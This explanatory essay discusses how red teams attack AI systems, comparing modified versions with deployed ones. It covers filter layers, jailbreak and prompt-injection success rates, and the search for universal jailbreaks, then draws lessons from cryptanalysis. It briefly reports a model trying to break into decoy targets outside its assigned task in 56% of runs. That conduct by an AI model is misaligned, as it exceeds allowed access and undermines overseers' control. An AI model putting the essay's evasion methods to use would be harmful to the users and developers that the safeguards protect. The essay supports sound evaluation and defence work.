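# Should safety evaluators attack a modified AI system or the deployed one?

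## What does it mean to attack a modified system?

Companies that build AI systems test them by attacking them before release, and often for as long as they are in use. In this practice, called red teaming, people or programs working for the defender look for inputs that make a system do something its developer has tried to prevent, such as helping with a cyberattack or leaking a user's private data. Government institutes and specialist firms do similar work from outside. The system that testers attack often differs somewhat from the one the public uses. Testers may get a version with a filter switched off, see inside the model while it works, or practise on a different model altogether. These changes can make attacks much easier to find, but they also make it harder to know whether the attacks would work on the deployed system, and how often.

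### The parts of a deployed system

The AI models behind today's chatbots are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a system as one or more models integrated with other components, such as a chat interface. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) uses the word more broadly, to include monitoring, engineering staff and even users. The broader definition is useful here because some protections against misuse depend on people and take effect only after a conversation has ended.

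A deployed AI system typically has several safeguards. An input filter, often a second model, scores each request for harmfulness and blocks it if the score is too high. If the request gets through, it reaches the main model, which the developer has trained to refuse harmful requests. If the model answers, an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. The developer also monitors accounts for patterns of abuse and can ban the people responsible.

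*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) describes an experiment that put a filter called Jev around a language model and recorded whether each request was blocked at the input, refused by the model, blocked at the output, or answered. Jev checked an answer only when the request had received a middling score at the input. In one configuration, the input filter alone stopped 517 prompts from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and 24 prompts from XSTest that only look harmful. A block and a refusal can look much the same to the person typing, so an outside tester who gets no answer may not know which safeguard was responsible or which one to work on next.

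Commercial systems have a similar structure. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the company released GPT-6 Astra, lists three layers: trained refusals, system-level classifiers (another name for filters of this sort), and "offline detection and threat disruption". Some of OpenAI's classifiers work on the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer, as well as on text. The model also refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk.

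So two people who send the same words may be using different systems. The system also changes over time. Wang and colleagues point out that a developer who hosts a model can patch it soon after detecting a new attack. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), allows for such changes. Alongside safeguards that prevent harmful behaviour and safeguards that keep the wrong people out, it includes maintenance safeguards, which keep the others effective. "The deployed system" is therefore shorthand for a particular configuration, facing a particular kind of user, on a particular date.

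### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and how testers count them

In its standard vocabulary for attacks on AI, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines a jailbreak as an attack in which the system's own user tries to get around restrictions on the model's output through prompts. A universal jailbreak is a single method that defeats the safeguards across a whole class of forbidden requests, which makes it far more valuable to an attacker than a trick that works once.

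Prompt injection exploits the fact that language models receive instructions and data in a single stream. The model can therefore mistake the application designer's rules, the user's message and the contents of a web page for one another. In a direct prompt injection, the user writes something that overrides the designer's rules. In an indirect one, a third party plants instructions in a document or web page that the model later reads for someone else. NIST observes that the user is often the victim of an indirect injection. Banning the account then does little good, because it belongs to the person under attack.

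Red teams may report only whether they found a working attack. They may also report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts or of harmful requests on which an attack succeeded, or the number of hours or queries they needed to succeed.

Attack success rates need the most care. Wang and colleagues imagine a red team that makes one brilliant attempt, succeeds and stops, and so reports a success rate of 100%. If the team had also tried 99 attacks that failed, it would have reported 1%, even though the model would be equally vulnerable.

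Measured success rates also depend on how attempts are counted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for that release, reports that Astra resisted indirect prompt injections from OpenAI's own automated attacker 99.79% of the time, averaged over queries. The security firm Gray Swan used a different set of 1,810 attacks and estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference in attacks presumably explains part of the gap between Astra's two results, but counting success over 15 attempts also widens it. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 15 attempts, a *p* of only 0.6% gives nearly 9%. Real attempts are not independent, and some scenarios are much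 easier to attack than others, so the formula is only a guide to how quickly the chance of success grows with repeated attempts.

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a success, and their method can misjudge a response. The automatic check in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* looked for keywords that signal a refusal, and in one case it recorded a refusal even though the model had answered a question about pineapples joining political parties.

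A report that testers found no attack is hard to interpret without knowing how long they looked and what they had to work with. NIST cautions that current evaluations may underestimate the vulnerabilities that people with more time, resources or luck could exploit.

### What the attacker knows

Every such test assumes a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can reach, and what resources they have. Threat models usually describe the attacker's knowledge by three levels of access.

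With white-box access, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the model's architecture and weights. NIST calls this a very strong assumption and says the main reason for making it is to test a system against the worst possible adversary. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs through the ordinary interface. Some services also return the probabilities the model gave to alternative words, which give an attacker much more information than the text alone. Grey-box access covers everything in between, such as knowing a model's architecture but not its weights.

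Wang and colleagues question how realistic the levels at both ends are. A criminal who held a model's weights would have little reason to spend weeks looking for a clever prompt, because a few rounds of further training are generally enough to break the safeguards. A criminal at the ordinary interface cannot send unlimited queries without risking a ban or alerting the developer, though many published black-box attacks assume unlimited queries. They accept, however, that a company that plans to keep its weights private may still want to attack its own model with white-box access, because a model that survives has passed a harder test than real attackers are likely to pose.

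I think the complaint about white-box attacks turns on a distinction that the word "access" tends to blur.

NIST distinguishes knowing how a system works from being able to change it. It lists "model control", the ability to modify a model's parameters, as a separate capability. The same distinction helps classify what testers do.

### Four kinds of modification

Testers *open* a system when they get more information about it without changing its behaviour. Suppose a tester could see Jev's harmfulness score next to every blocked request. The filter would block the same requests as before, but the tester could now tell whether a new wording had moved the score towards the threshold, while an ordinary user would see only that the request was blocked. White-box access goes further by letting testers compute the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input changes the model's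 output fastest. They can then replace much of the guesswork with a guided search.

Evaluators *weaken* a system when they remove a safeguard and keep the rest. For example, OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests of Astra on the main model without the production safeguards, and OpenAI says these tests measure only one layer of its protection. They don't show whether a successful attack would also get past the filters.

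Testers *alter* a system when they change the computation inside the model. They can retrain its weights, push its activations in some direction while it runs, or replace one step of the calculation with another. For example, a short round of extra training, called fine-tuning, can stop a model from refusing harmful requests. Developers also keep helpful-only models, which lack the training that makes a model refuse such requests.

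It seems safer to count helpful-only models as altered rather than just weakened, even if trained refusal is itself a safeguard. A filter is separate from the main model, so switching it off leaves that model unchanged. But refusal is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so a version without it may differ in other, unintended ways. Bengio and colleagues report side effects of this sort from "unlearning", a related technique that trains a model to lose specific dangerous knowledge and can disturb its other abilities.

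Finally, testers *replace* a system when they attack a surrogate, a different model or pipeline that stands in for the target. A tester who cannot see a company's weights might use gradients to find attacks on an open-weight model, whose weights are public, and then try those attacks on the company's product. NIST considers this a feasible way to attack closed systems because some attacks transfer, meaning that an attack found on one model also succeeds on another.

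Tests often combine these modifications. The downloaded surrogate is a different model from the deployed one, and its weights are also open. A helpful-only model with its filters off has been altered and also has weaker defenses. If a test is labeled only "white-box", readers can miss several differences from the deployed system, each of which may affect the result.

### Three reasons to test

Whether a modification matters depends on what the test is for, and people who disagree about red teaming sometimes have different purposes in mind.

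One purpose is to find flaws and fix them. For this, a developer wants to find as many distinct attacks as possible, quickly, and to have some idea of why each one works. After a fix, the developer can try the old attacks again. OpenAI, for example, reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods on Astra to make sure that none of them worked again. The success rate matters little here, because an attack on a modified version is useful if it leads the developer to a weakness worth repairing.

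Another is to estimate how hard the system is for a real attacker to misuse. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* sets out how a hypothetical developer could do this. Red teamers estimate how much effort a malicious person would need to evade the safeguards. The developer then uses an "uplift model" to combine that estimate with evidence about the model's dangerous capabilities and likely attackers, and judges how much the safeguards would reduce actual misuse. The developer therefore wants to measure inconveniences too, such as a ban that delays an attacker by a day or a filter that blocks something without indicating why. The test doesn't have to be run on the complete deployed system. AISI acknowledges that evaluating all the safeguards at once is often impractical, and describes testing the components separately and then combining the results.

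Evaluators may instead want to know what the model could do if every safeguard failed. Safeguards get in the way of measuring this capability, because when a model refuses a question, evaluators can't tell whether it knew the answer. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, ran its capability tests of Astra with the production classifiers off. For some tests it used a helpful-only version, and for others it used an ordinary pre-release version and left refused questions out of the score. OpenAI's reported 57.8% on VCT, one of SecureBio's tests of biological knowledge, excludes refusals in this way. This method is simple, but it assumes that the model would have done about as well on the questions it refused, which may well be the dangerous ones.

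A result produced for one of these purposes is easily misread as serving another. In a test reported in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into decoy targets, planted outside its assigned task, in 56% of runs. OpenAI added that the test ran without cyber safeguards and did not reflect normal use. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. A red team that fails to get past a deployed system's filters has learned little about how much dangerous knowledge the underlying model has.

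An evaluator therefore has to decide which system to search for attacks and which system the reported result should describe, and the two can differ. A team could spend a week searching an opened or weakened version, then try everything it found through the ordinary interface and report only what still worked. It could also publish the results from the modified version as they stand. A team that searches only the deployed system may miss attacks that a more patient adversary will find later, but a report based only on a modified system may include failures that no outsider could cause.

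## What can an attack on a modified system prove about the deployed one?

Let S(D) be the set of inputs that succeed as attacks on the deployed system D, and S(M) the set that succeed on a modified version M. An input can be a single message or a whole scripted conversation. Evaluators ultimately want to know whether S(D) has any members and how hard an outsider would have to work to find one. A search on M finds members of S(M). How much these reveal about D depends on how the two sets overlap, which varies with the kind of modification.

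### Searching in one place and checking in another

If an input makes the deployed system misbehave, the claim that it never misbehaves is false, whether testers found the input by computing gradients, practising on a weaker version or copying an idea from a forum. But an input that works on the modified system may not work on the deployed one. Testers can therefore search wherever it is easiest, as long as they then try what they find on the deployed system.

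*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) used weaker versions of two simulated agents, a racing car and a humanoid that had to stay standing, to find failures in the fully trained ones. In the median case, a fully trained humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would have needed more than 300,000 episodes, longer than the agent's whole training, for a 95% chance of seeing a single fall. The researchers instead trained a network to predict which starting conditions lead to failure, using records from earlier in training, when the agent failed far more often. They then ran the finished agent from the conditions the network rated most dangerous. This took 198 times fewer episodes than random testing to find a crash, and 3,100 times fewer to find a fall. The researchers counted only failures of the finished agent, so the weaker versions affected only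 how quickly those failures were found.

They also tried a simpler method, replaying the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. This was often much faster than random testing, but for one humanoid it found no failures. The agent had learned to handle those conditions but still fell from others. OpenAI's reruns of old jailbreaks on GPT-6 Astra have the same limitation.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an input has a probability of success on D, and whether it belongs in S(D) depends on an agreed threshold, such as one success in 100 tries. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to the open-weight model Llama 2, 100 times each, with no jailbreak. The same requests had never succeeded against that model in their main benchmark, but over 100 tries an automatic judge that scored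 how specific and convincing the answers were found at least one success for half of them. A tester who tries a candidate once on D and gets a refusal may therefore discard an attack that works.

A poor judge causes the opposite error, overstating the attack's success. When Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, a judge based only on refusal phrases put the success rate at 96.0% across three models, while a judge based on content put it at 2.7%. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 final responses were just the request translated back into English.

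### When a safeguard can only block

Suppose M is D with one filter switched off, and the filter can only let an exchange through unchanged or block it. If an input is in S(D), meaning it succeeds on D, the filter must have let it through, because a blocked exchange gives the attacker nothing. When the filter lets an exchange through, D does exactly what M does, so the input also succeeds on M. Therefore S(D) ⊆ S(M).

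The same reasoning applies when outputs are random. For any given input, an attack is no more likely to succeed on D than on M. The reasoning fails if the attacker wants to get innocent users blocked, because then the filter itself does the damage.

If S(M) is empty, S(D) must be empty too. A developer who could prove that M resists every attack would not need to test the filter. But nobody can try every input, and a limited search for attacks on M that finds none doesn't show that S(M) is empty.

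In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018), Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues define an image classifier's adversarial risk as its average error when an ideal attacker makes the worst permitted change to each test image. Evaluators can't compute this, so they measure the error caused by a particular attack. The error from any particular attack is a lower bound on the true risk. The researchers call the gap between the two the model's "obscurity" to that attack.

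Even a thorough search can miss many jailbreaks. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined 67 published and in-house jailbreak techniques and tested the combinations on commercial models. They counted a combination as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five domains, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Against Grok 4.5, 1,000 random combinations included 63 universal jailbreaks, while 500 combinations picked by an experienced red-teamer included 385. The counts against Gemini 3.1 Pro were 18 and 231. For both models, the random search alone would have missed most of the universal jailbreaks the expert found.

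The inclusion also allows S(M) to be much larger than S(D). *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a red-teaming exercise against a model guarded by input and output filters. Some well-known universal jailbreaks that work on models without such filters were not among the successful attacks. A search of the unguarded model could have returned many of these jailbreaks, all useless against D.

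### Modifications that break the inclusion

Some safeguards rewrite inputs instead of blocking them. A developer might have a second model paraphrase each document before it reaches the main model, or clean up an image before it reaches a classifier. If r(x) is the rewritten form of an input x, then the deployed system D responds to x as M, the system without the rewriting step, responds to r(x). An input that is harmless on M can therefore succeed on D if the rewriting turns it into an attack that works on M.

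Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a network cleaned up images of handwritten digits before they reached a classifier. The network helped against attackers who didn't know about it, but the network and classifier together were more vulnerable to white-box attack than the classifier alone.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues also tested a similar cleaning network that had won a competition for defences. Its designers had attacked the classifier without the network and then fed the resulting images to the defended system, which still classified 75% of them correctly. When Uesato and colleagues computed gradients through the network and the classifier together, accuracy fell to 0%. The designers had missed these attacks because they searched for them on the undefended classifier.

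A proof that M resists every possible input would also show that D is safe, because M would resist every rewritten input too. This doesn't help in the image experiments, where "every input" means every image within a small distance of the original, and a rewriting step can move an image outside that range.

The inclusion also fails for helpful-only models, but for a different reason: trained refusal is part of the model's weights, so removing it produces another model. OpenAI's researchers had to account for differences between models when they compared two styles of safety training in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). The company had released a model trained in each style, but the two also differed in architecture, data and general ability. To isolate the effect, the researchers trained a separate pair of models meant to differ only in safety training. A developer who compares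 a product with a helpful-only model trained on a different recipe cannot isolate the effect in this way.

Such differences can matter even for attacks that don't involve refusal. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* that models that are better at following instructions are in some cases easier to hijack through planted text. If training for helpfulness alone changes how readily a model follows instructions, a helpful-only version could be easier or harder to hijack than the deployed one. A more basic problem is that the helpful-only model answers plainly harmful requests without any jailbreak, so for these requests almost everything is in S(M), and searching it reveals nothing about how to get past D's refusals.

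An attack that works on a surrogate may not work on the deployed model, and vice versa. The two models may share weaknesses, but how often they do is an empirical question, which a later section covers.

### Is it cheaper to search the modified system?

Searching M can be worthwhile even if most attacks found on M fail on D, provided the search finds candidates fast enough. Let p_D be the chance that one attempt on D succeeds, and c_D the money, time or queries the attempt takes. Searching D directly then yields p_D / c_D confirmed attacks per unit of that resource.

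On M, an attempt costs c_M and succeeds with probability p_M. Each success then needs a check on D. The check costs v, and the attack works there with probability t, the transfer probability. The average attempt on M therefore costs c_M + p_M v, including its share of the checking, and produces p_M t confirmed attacks. The yield per unit of cost is

p_M t / (c_M + p_M v).

Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability p_D = 0.001 on D and p_M = 0.05 on M, and every attempt and every check takes one unit of effort. Searching D directly yields 0.001 confirmed attacks per unit of effort. If a tenth of the attacks found on M transfer to D, searching M yields 0.05 × 0.1 / 1.05, or about 0.0048, which is 4.8 times as many. If only a hundredth transfer, it yields about 0.00048, roughly half as many as searching D directly.

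The two methods take the same number of attempts on average when t = 0.021. Finding a candidate on M takes 20 attempts on average and checking it on D takes one more, for a total of 21, while finding an attack on D directly takes 1,000. Starting with M therefore takes fewer attempts if more than 21 in 1,000 candidates also work on D. Testers seldom know t in advance, but they can estimate it roughly with a few dozen checks. If t were 0.1, 50 independent checks would all fail only about 0.5% of the time.

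Suppose the filter can only block, and testers draw their guesses from the same pool whichever system they attack. A guess then succeeds on D exactly when it succeeds on M and gets past the filter, so p_D = p_M t. In the example, this makes t equal to 0.02, just below break-even. Switching off the filter and guessing as before gains nothing, and the checks make it slightly worse than attacking D directly. Attacking M can help only if attempts on it take fewer resources, or if testers use the results to make better guesses.

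Attempts on the modified system can take less time than attempts on the deployed one. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) recommends suspending account bans during the main red-teaming exercise, because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks.

The gains with the simulated agents came from better guesses. In a simplified model that Uesato, Kumar and colleagues use to explain their method, a weaker agent fails in the same situations as the final one but r times as often. A predictor of failures then gets r times as many examples and learns r times faster. They acknowledge that the method does not work if the final agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones.

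Attacks that fail to transfer can also be useful, although the formula gives them no value. In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) attacked image classifiers that they could only query. They first altered each image until it fooled their own local models, then tried it on the target. If it failed there, they used it as the starting point for a direct search. On a set of handwritten digits, one version of this attack needed 282 queries to the target per successful image, against 1,610 for direct search alone. Excluding images that transferred immediately, the number still fell from 3,248 to 770. The benefit depended on how similar the models were. Against a target trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and hardened against attacks, ordinary local models reduced the number of queries by only 3.8%, while hardened local models reduced it by 20.5%. These figures don't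 include the work done on the local models.

Checks may cost much more than attempts, because testers have to try a jailbreak on many requests to establish that it is universal. Timm and colleagues modelled an attacker who screens each candidate on 8 requests and runs the full test of 103 only on those that pass. If s is the average chance of passing the screen, a candidate takes 8 + 95s tests on average. This has the same form as c_M + p_M v, although here both stages use the deployed system. They estimated that finding a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons on Grok 4.5 costs $102 with screening and $719 without. Unlike the simple yield formula, their estimate also discounts near-duplicates. A weakened system might produce 100 confirmed attacks that are all variations on one trick, which a single repair could stop.

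### What successes and failures leave out

People who search M tend to find the easiest attacks on M, which are often the ones the missing safeguard was built to stop. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues tested a detector that flags unusual-looking images, and it caught 99.7% of the altered images made by an attacker who ignored it. When they instead searched for images that would both fool the classifier and look normal to the detector, it caught none. The detector could only block, so the inclusion held in both cases, but the transfer rate t rose from 0.003 to 1 once the search accounted for the detector. A low transfer rate may therefore reflect how the testers searched more than how well D is protected.

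The same thing can happen when testers pool attacks from several systems. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a report on a public red-teaming competition, notes that most of the attacks in the resulting benchmark were developed against the more susceptible models, because participants found far fewer that worked on the robust ones. A model that does well on such a benchmark has mainly resisted attacks developed against weaker models.

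For accidental failures, statisticians can correct for a search that concentrates on hard cases. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues oversampled dangerous starting conditions, then weighted each failure by the condition's probability in normal use divided by its probability of being sampled. The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the ordinary failure rate. For the humanoid, it took 15,000 experiments to get reliably within a factor of three of the true rate, compared with 510,000 for random sampling. Red teams can't easily use this correction because it requires a known distribution of normal conditions, and attackers choose inputs that suit their goals.

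When a search finds nothing, the usual way to quantify the result is the rule of three. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that n independent tries all fail, equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. So after 1,000 tries without a success, evaluators can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 0.3%. Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of such trials, says they should also ask how thorough the methods for detecting side effects were.

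When the n tries are attacks, the 3/n bound applies only to the search method that produced them. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and used the bound to estimate that an attacker would need to spend at least $14,200 in each domain to find one by their method. They say their result "does not guarantee security". Their techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, and even if they had sampled these uniformly, a rate just under 0.3% would allow about 300,000 universal jailbreaks. They also left out attacks that adjust to the target's responses, which they say can be especially effective against the most robust systems.

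The tries must also be independent, and the judge must detect successes. Fifty rewordings of one trick are much weaker evidence than 50 different tricks. The automatic judges that Timm and colleagues used missed 23.6% of the responses that people had labelled as successful jailbreaks. In a simple count of responses, that miss rate would raise the bound from 3/n to about 3.9/n. The rule doesn't apply to an adaptive attacker, who learns from each failure, because the chance of success changes from try to try.

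A confirmed attack on the deployed system proves that it has a flaw, but gives little evidence of how much effort an outsider would need to find it. Red teams often have help that outsiders lack. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends giving them extra advantages because a real attacker might put in much more effort. This is a sensible way to find flaws, but nobody knows how many hours of an outsider's effort a given advantage replaces.

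Clymer and colleagues try to estimate directly how much safeguards slow an outsider down, using a detailed version of the uplift model that AISI describes. Someone who makes Q requests per day to an unprotected model needs r/Q days to make r harmful requests. With safeguards, they need r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time spent evading the safeguards. To measure E(r), a red team works against safeguards that closely match the deployed ones. When a tester does something that would have led to a ban, the organisers announce it and add time to the tester's total. A separate team works out how much time to add by trying to get around the ban system. The time it takes to find an attack with access to the model's weights doesn't provide a value for E(r).

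The direction of the bias depends on what evaluators report. If they publish the success rate on M as an estimate for D, they usually make D look weaker than it is. If they report only how many of the attacks they found on M work on D, they usually make D look stronger than it is, because they never looked for attacks suited to D. The table gives the likely direction for each modification.

| Modification | Reporting the success rate on M | Reporting only which attacks from M work on D |
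|---|---|---|
| Opening the system, with its behaviour unchanged | Right about which flaws exist; makes them look too easy for an outsider to find | The same, since every attack carries over |
| Switching off a filter that can only block | D looks too weak | D looks too strong if the search ignored the filter |
| Suspending account bans | D looks too weak, because an outsider would lose time to bans | Right about flaws; understates an outsider's effort |
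| Removing a step that rewrites inputs | Could go either way | D looks too strong, sometimes drastically |
| Using a helpful-only model | D looks far too weak on plain harmful requests; could go either way on other attacks | D looks too strong, because the search never had to overcome refusals |
| Attacking a surrogate | Could go either way | D looks too strong, more so the less the two models have in common |

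## Why do cryptographers attack weakened ciphers and assume powerful attackers?

Cryptographers also help the attacker and weaken the target, and they have done so long enough to learn which results were early signs of real breaks. Much of their work concerns ciphers, procedures that use a secret key to turn a readable message (the plaintext) into a scrambled one (the ciphertext). A paper on a new attack separately states what the attacker could see and request, and how much of the cipher the attack covers.

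### The enemy knows the system

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born linguist teaching in Paris, listed six requirements for military ciphers in *La cryptographie militaire*. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, was that the system must not depend on secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The third was that correspondents must be able to remember the key without notes and change it at will. An army can't hide a procedure that hundreds of clerks use every day, but if all the secrecy is in a key that is easy to change, an army that loses its manual only has to pick a new key.

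Claude Shannon turned the principle into a mathematical assumption in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). He assumed that the enemy knows every transformation the cipher can perform and how likely each key is, but not which key is in use. He defended this assumption as "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because enemies eventually find out how a system works. He also pointed out that if the enemy doesn't know which cipher is in use, that choice can be treated as part of the key. Secretly choosing among eight ciphers therefore adds at most three bits to the key, since 2^3 = 8, which is little benefit when the key already has 128 bits.

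### Games with an oracle

An enemy may also be able to get messages encrypted. Cryptographers describe this as a game between an attacker and a challenger who holds the key. The attacker sends requests to an oracle, an idealised service that applies the key and returns only the result. In a known-plaintext attack, the attacker sees messages and their ciphertexts but doesn't choose the messages. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker chooses them. In a chosen-ciphertext attack, the attacker can also submit ciphertexts and see their decryptions.

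The game needs a definition of winning. Recovering the key is an obvious win, but a cipher can leak a lot without giving up its key. In the 1980s Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali proposed a stricter standard: an attacker shouldn't be able to tell which of two messages a ciphertext contains, even after choosing both messages. The chosen-plaintext version of the game goes like this:

1. The challenger picks a random key.
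2. The attacker sends messages to the encryption oracle and reads the ciphertexts.
3. The attacker picks two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁.
4. The challenger tosses a fair coin to choose one of them and returns its encryption.
5. The attacker may go on using the oracle, even on m₀ and m₁.
6. The attacker guesses which message the challenger encrypted.

If the guess is right with probability P, the attacker's advantage is 2 × |P − ½|, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for always being right. A scheme is secure in this sense if no attacker with feasible computing power has more than a negligible advantage. In the chosen-ciphertext version, the oracle also decrypts any ciphertext except the one from step 4, because decrypting that one would reveal the answer.

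A scheme that always encrypts the same message in the same way fails, because in step 5 the attacker can ask for the encryption of m₀ and compare it with the challenge, which gives an advantage of 1. An eavesdropper could use the same flaw to notice that an embassy had sent the same order twice. Real systems therefore mix a new value, such as a counter, into each encryption.

Few eavesdroppers can get any message they like encrypted, but attackers have sometimes had more access than defenders expected. In 1942, US codebreakers suspected that "AF" in Japanese naval messages meant Midway. They had Midway send an unencrypted report that it was short of fresh water, and soon afterwards they read a Japanese message saying that AF was short of water. In 1998, Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that some web servers leaked information about the decrypted contents of any ciphertext sent to them, because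 they returned a distinctive error when those contents were badly formatted. Designers also can't foresee every way others will use a cipher.

A chosen-plaintext attacker can always pick messages at random, so a cipher that withstands this attacker also withstands a known-plaintext attacker. The reverse doesn't follow, but for some attacks cryptographers can calculate how much choosing the messages helps. Differential attacks need pairs of messages that differ in a particular way. An attacker who chooses the messages can make 2^r such pairs from 2^(r+1) messages, while one who sees only random messages must collect enough of them for 2^r pairs to occur by chance. D random messages form about D²/2 pairs, and if messages are n bits long, each pair has the right difference with probability 2^−n, so D must be about 2^((r+n+1)/2). With 64-bit messages and 2^40 pairs, the attacker needs 2^52.5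 random messages instead of 2^41 chosen ones, or about 2,900 times as many.

Sun, List and Zhang (2026) extended this old calculation to more elaborate attacks in *Revisiting the Transferability of Chosen- to Known-plaintext Attacks*. They found that the version of an attack that works best with chosen messages is not always the best one to convert into an attack that uses known messages.

### Fewer rounds

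The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) encrypts data in 16-byte blocks. AES-128, the version with a 128-bit key, encrypts each block in ten nearly identical steps called rounds. Each round replaces every byte using a fixed table, moves and mixes the bytes, and combines them with part of the key. A single round gives little protection, and the cipher's strength comes from repeating it, so cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds, on which their attacks have a chance of working. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gives two reasons for this practice: the techniques might later extend to the full cipher, and the easier problem helps researchers estimate how strong the full cipher is.

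An attack can count as an advance even if nobody could carry it out. An attacker could in principle try all 2^128 keys, so cryptographers look for attacks that are clearly faster. The security margin is the number of rounds in the specification minus the largest number that such attacks have reached. For AES-128, published attacks reach seven of the ten rounds, which leaves a margin of three. A 2011 method covers all ten, but it is only about four times faster than trying every key, and *Improved Related-Key Attacks on AES-192* (Mazelet and Naya-Plasencia, 2026) describes it as just an improved exhaustive search.

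The best attacks on seven rounds of AES exploit a regularity in the middle of the cipher. When 256 inputs that differ only in their first byte go through four rounds, the first bytes of the results form a sequence. There are 2^2048 conceivable sequences, but four rounds of AES can produce at most 2^200 of them. The attacker stores the possible sequences in a table, guesses enough of the key to undo the outer rounds, and checks whether the resulting sequence is in the table. In an early version of the attack, breaking five rounds required guessing two bytes of the key at once, and breaking seven required guessing nine. Researchers can therefore see quite precisely why an additional round makes the attack harder.

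By 2013 refinements had brought the attack down to 2^99 operations. *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box* (Nasr and Carlini, July 2026) reduced this to between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4. Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos Preview had found a way to compare sequences without guessing one of the key bytes. A day after Anthropic announced the result, Bao, Guo and colleagues submitted *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES* (2026), which presents another improvement based on the S-box.

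Neither attack goes beyond seven rounds. Nasr and Carlini's attack still needs 2^105 chosen messages, which would take more than a million billion years to collect at a billion encryptions per second. An attacker who can't choose the messages needs even more. The least demanding seven-round attack that Sun and colleagues found for that setting uses about 2^116.5 messages. Earlier attacks in that setting reached at most six rounds.

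Since nobody can run the seven-round attack, Nasr and Carlini tested it on a miniature AES with 24-bit blocks. Trying every key of the miniature is faster than the attack, so the test shows only that the parts of the attack work together. They had to support their claim about the attack's speed on real AES separately, with proofs and timings of individual steps.

### A warning that came true

The hash function SHA-1 condenses a file of any length into a 160-bit fingerprint. Digital signatures made with it are trustworthy only if nobody can find a collision, which is a pair of different files with the same fingerprint. SHA-1 processes a file in blocks, using an 80-step procedure called the compression function to combine each block in turn with a running value. The standard fixes the initial running value.

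In a free-start collision the attacker also chooses the starting value. In June 2015 researchers found one for 76 of SHA-1's 80 steps in less than five days on a graphics card. Gutmann (2015), in *New attack on SHA-1*, explained to a cryptography mailing list that this was not an attack on the full SHA-1, because it required control of every input to the compression function. That October, *Freestart collision for full SHA-1* (Stevens, Karpman and Peyrin, 2015) reported a free-start collision for all 80 steps. The computation took ten days on 64 graphics processors and about 2^57.5 calls to the compression function.

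Real software doesn't let anyone choose the starting value, so no signature was in immediate danger. But Stevens and colleagues urged browser makers and certificate authorities to retire SHA-1 soon, and opposed a proposal to keep issuing SHA-1 certificates for another year. In February 2017, a team that included Stevens and Karpman produced two different PDF files with the same fingerprint, using the standard starting value. This took roughly 50 times as much computation as the free-start collision.

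Cryptographers knew of the flaw in SHA-1 before the free-start attack. *Too Much Crypto* (Aumasson, 2019) reports that a theoretical collision attack had been known since 2005, and that the 2017 collision used a refined version of it and took close to the predicted amount of computation. The free-start attack, on an easier target, mainly showed how cheaply graphics processors could do this kind of search.

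Users of MD5, an older hash function, had much longer to react. In *Collisions w/SHA-1 ~$100,000 TODAY*, a mailing-list reply written days after the SHA-1 announcement, Jovanovic (2015) recalled that MD5's free-start collisions came in 1996 and its first true collision in 2004. In 1996 nobody knew how to construct a true collision for MD5, but by 2015 researchers had a method for SHA-1 and lacked only the computing power. The warning time after a result on a modified target depends heavily on how much of the remaining work others have already done.

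### An alarming number that changed little

In 2009 Biryukov and Khovratovich published a related-key attack on all 14 rounds of AES-256, the version with a 256-bit key. It needed 2^99.5 operations, compared with 2^256 for trying every key. They left the cipher intact but assumed an attacker who can have data encrypted and decrypted under four secret keys and knows how those keys differ from one another. Well-designed protocols pick their keys at random and independently, so attackers don't normally get this kind of access.

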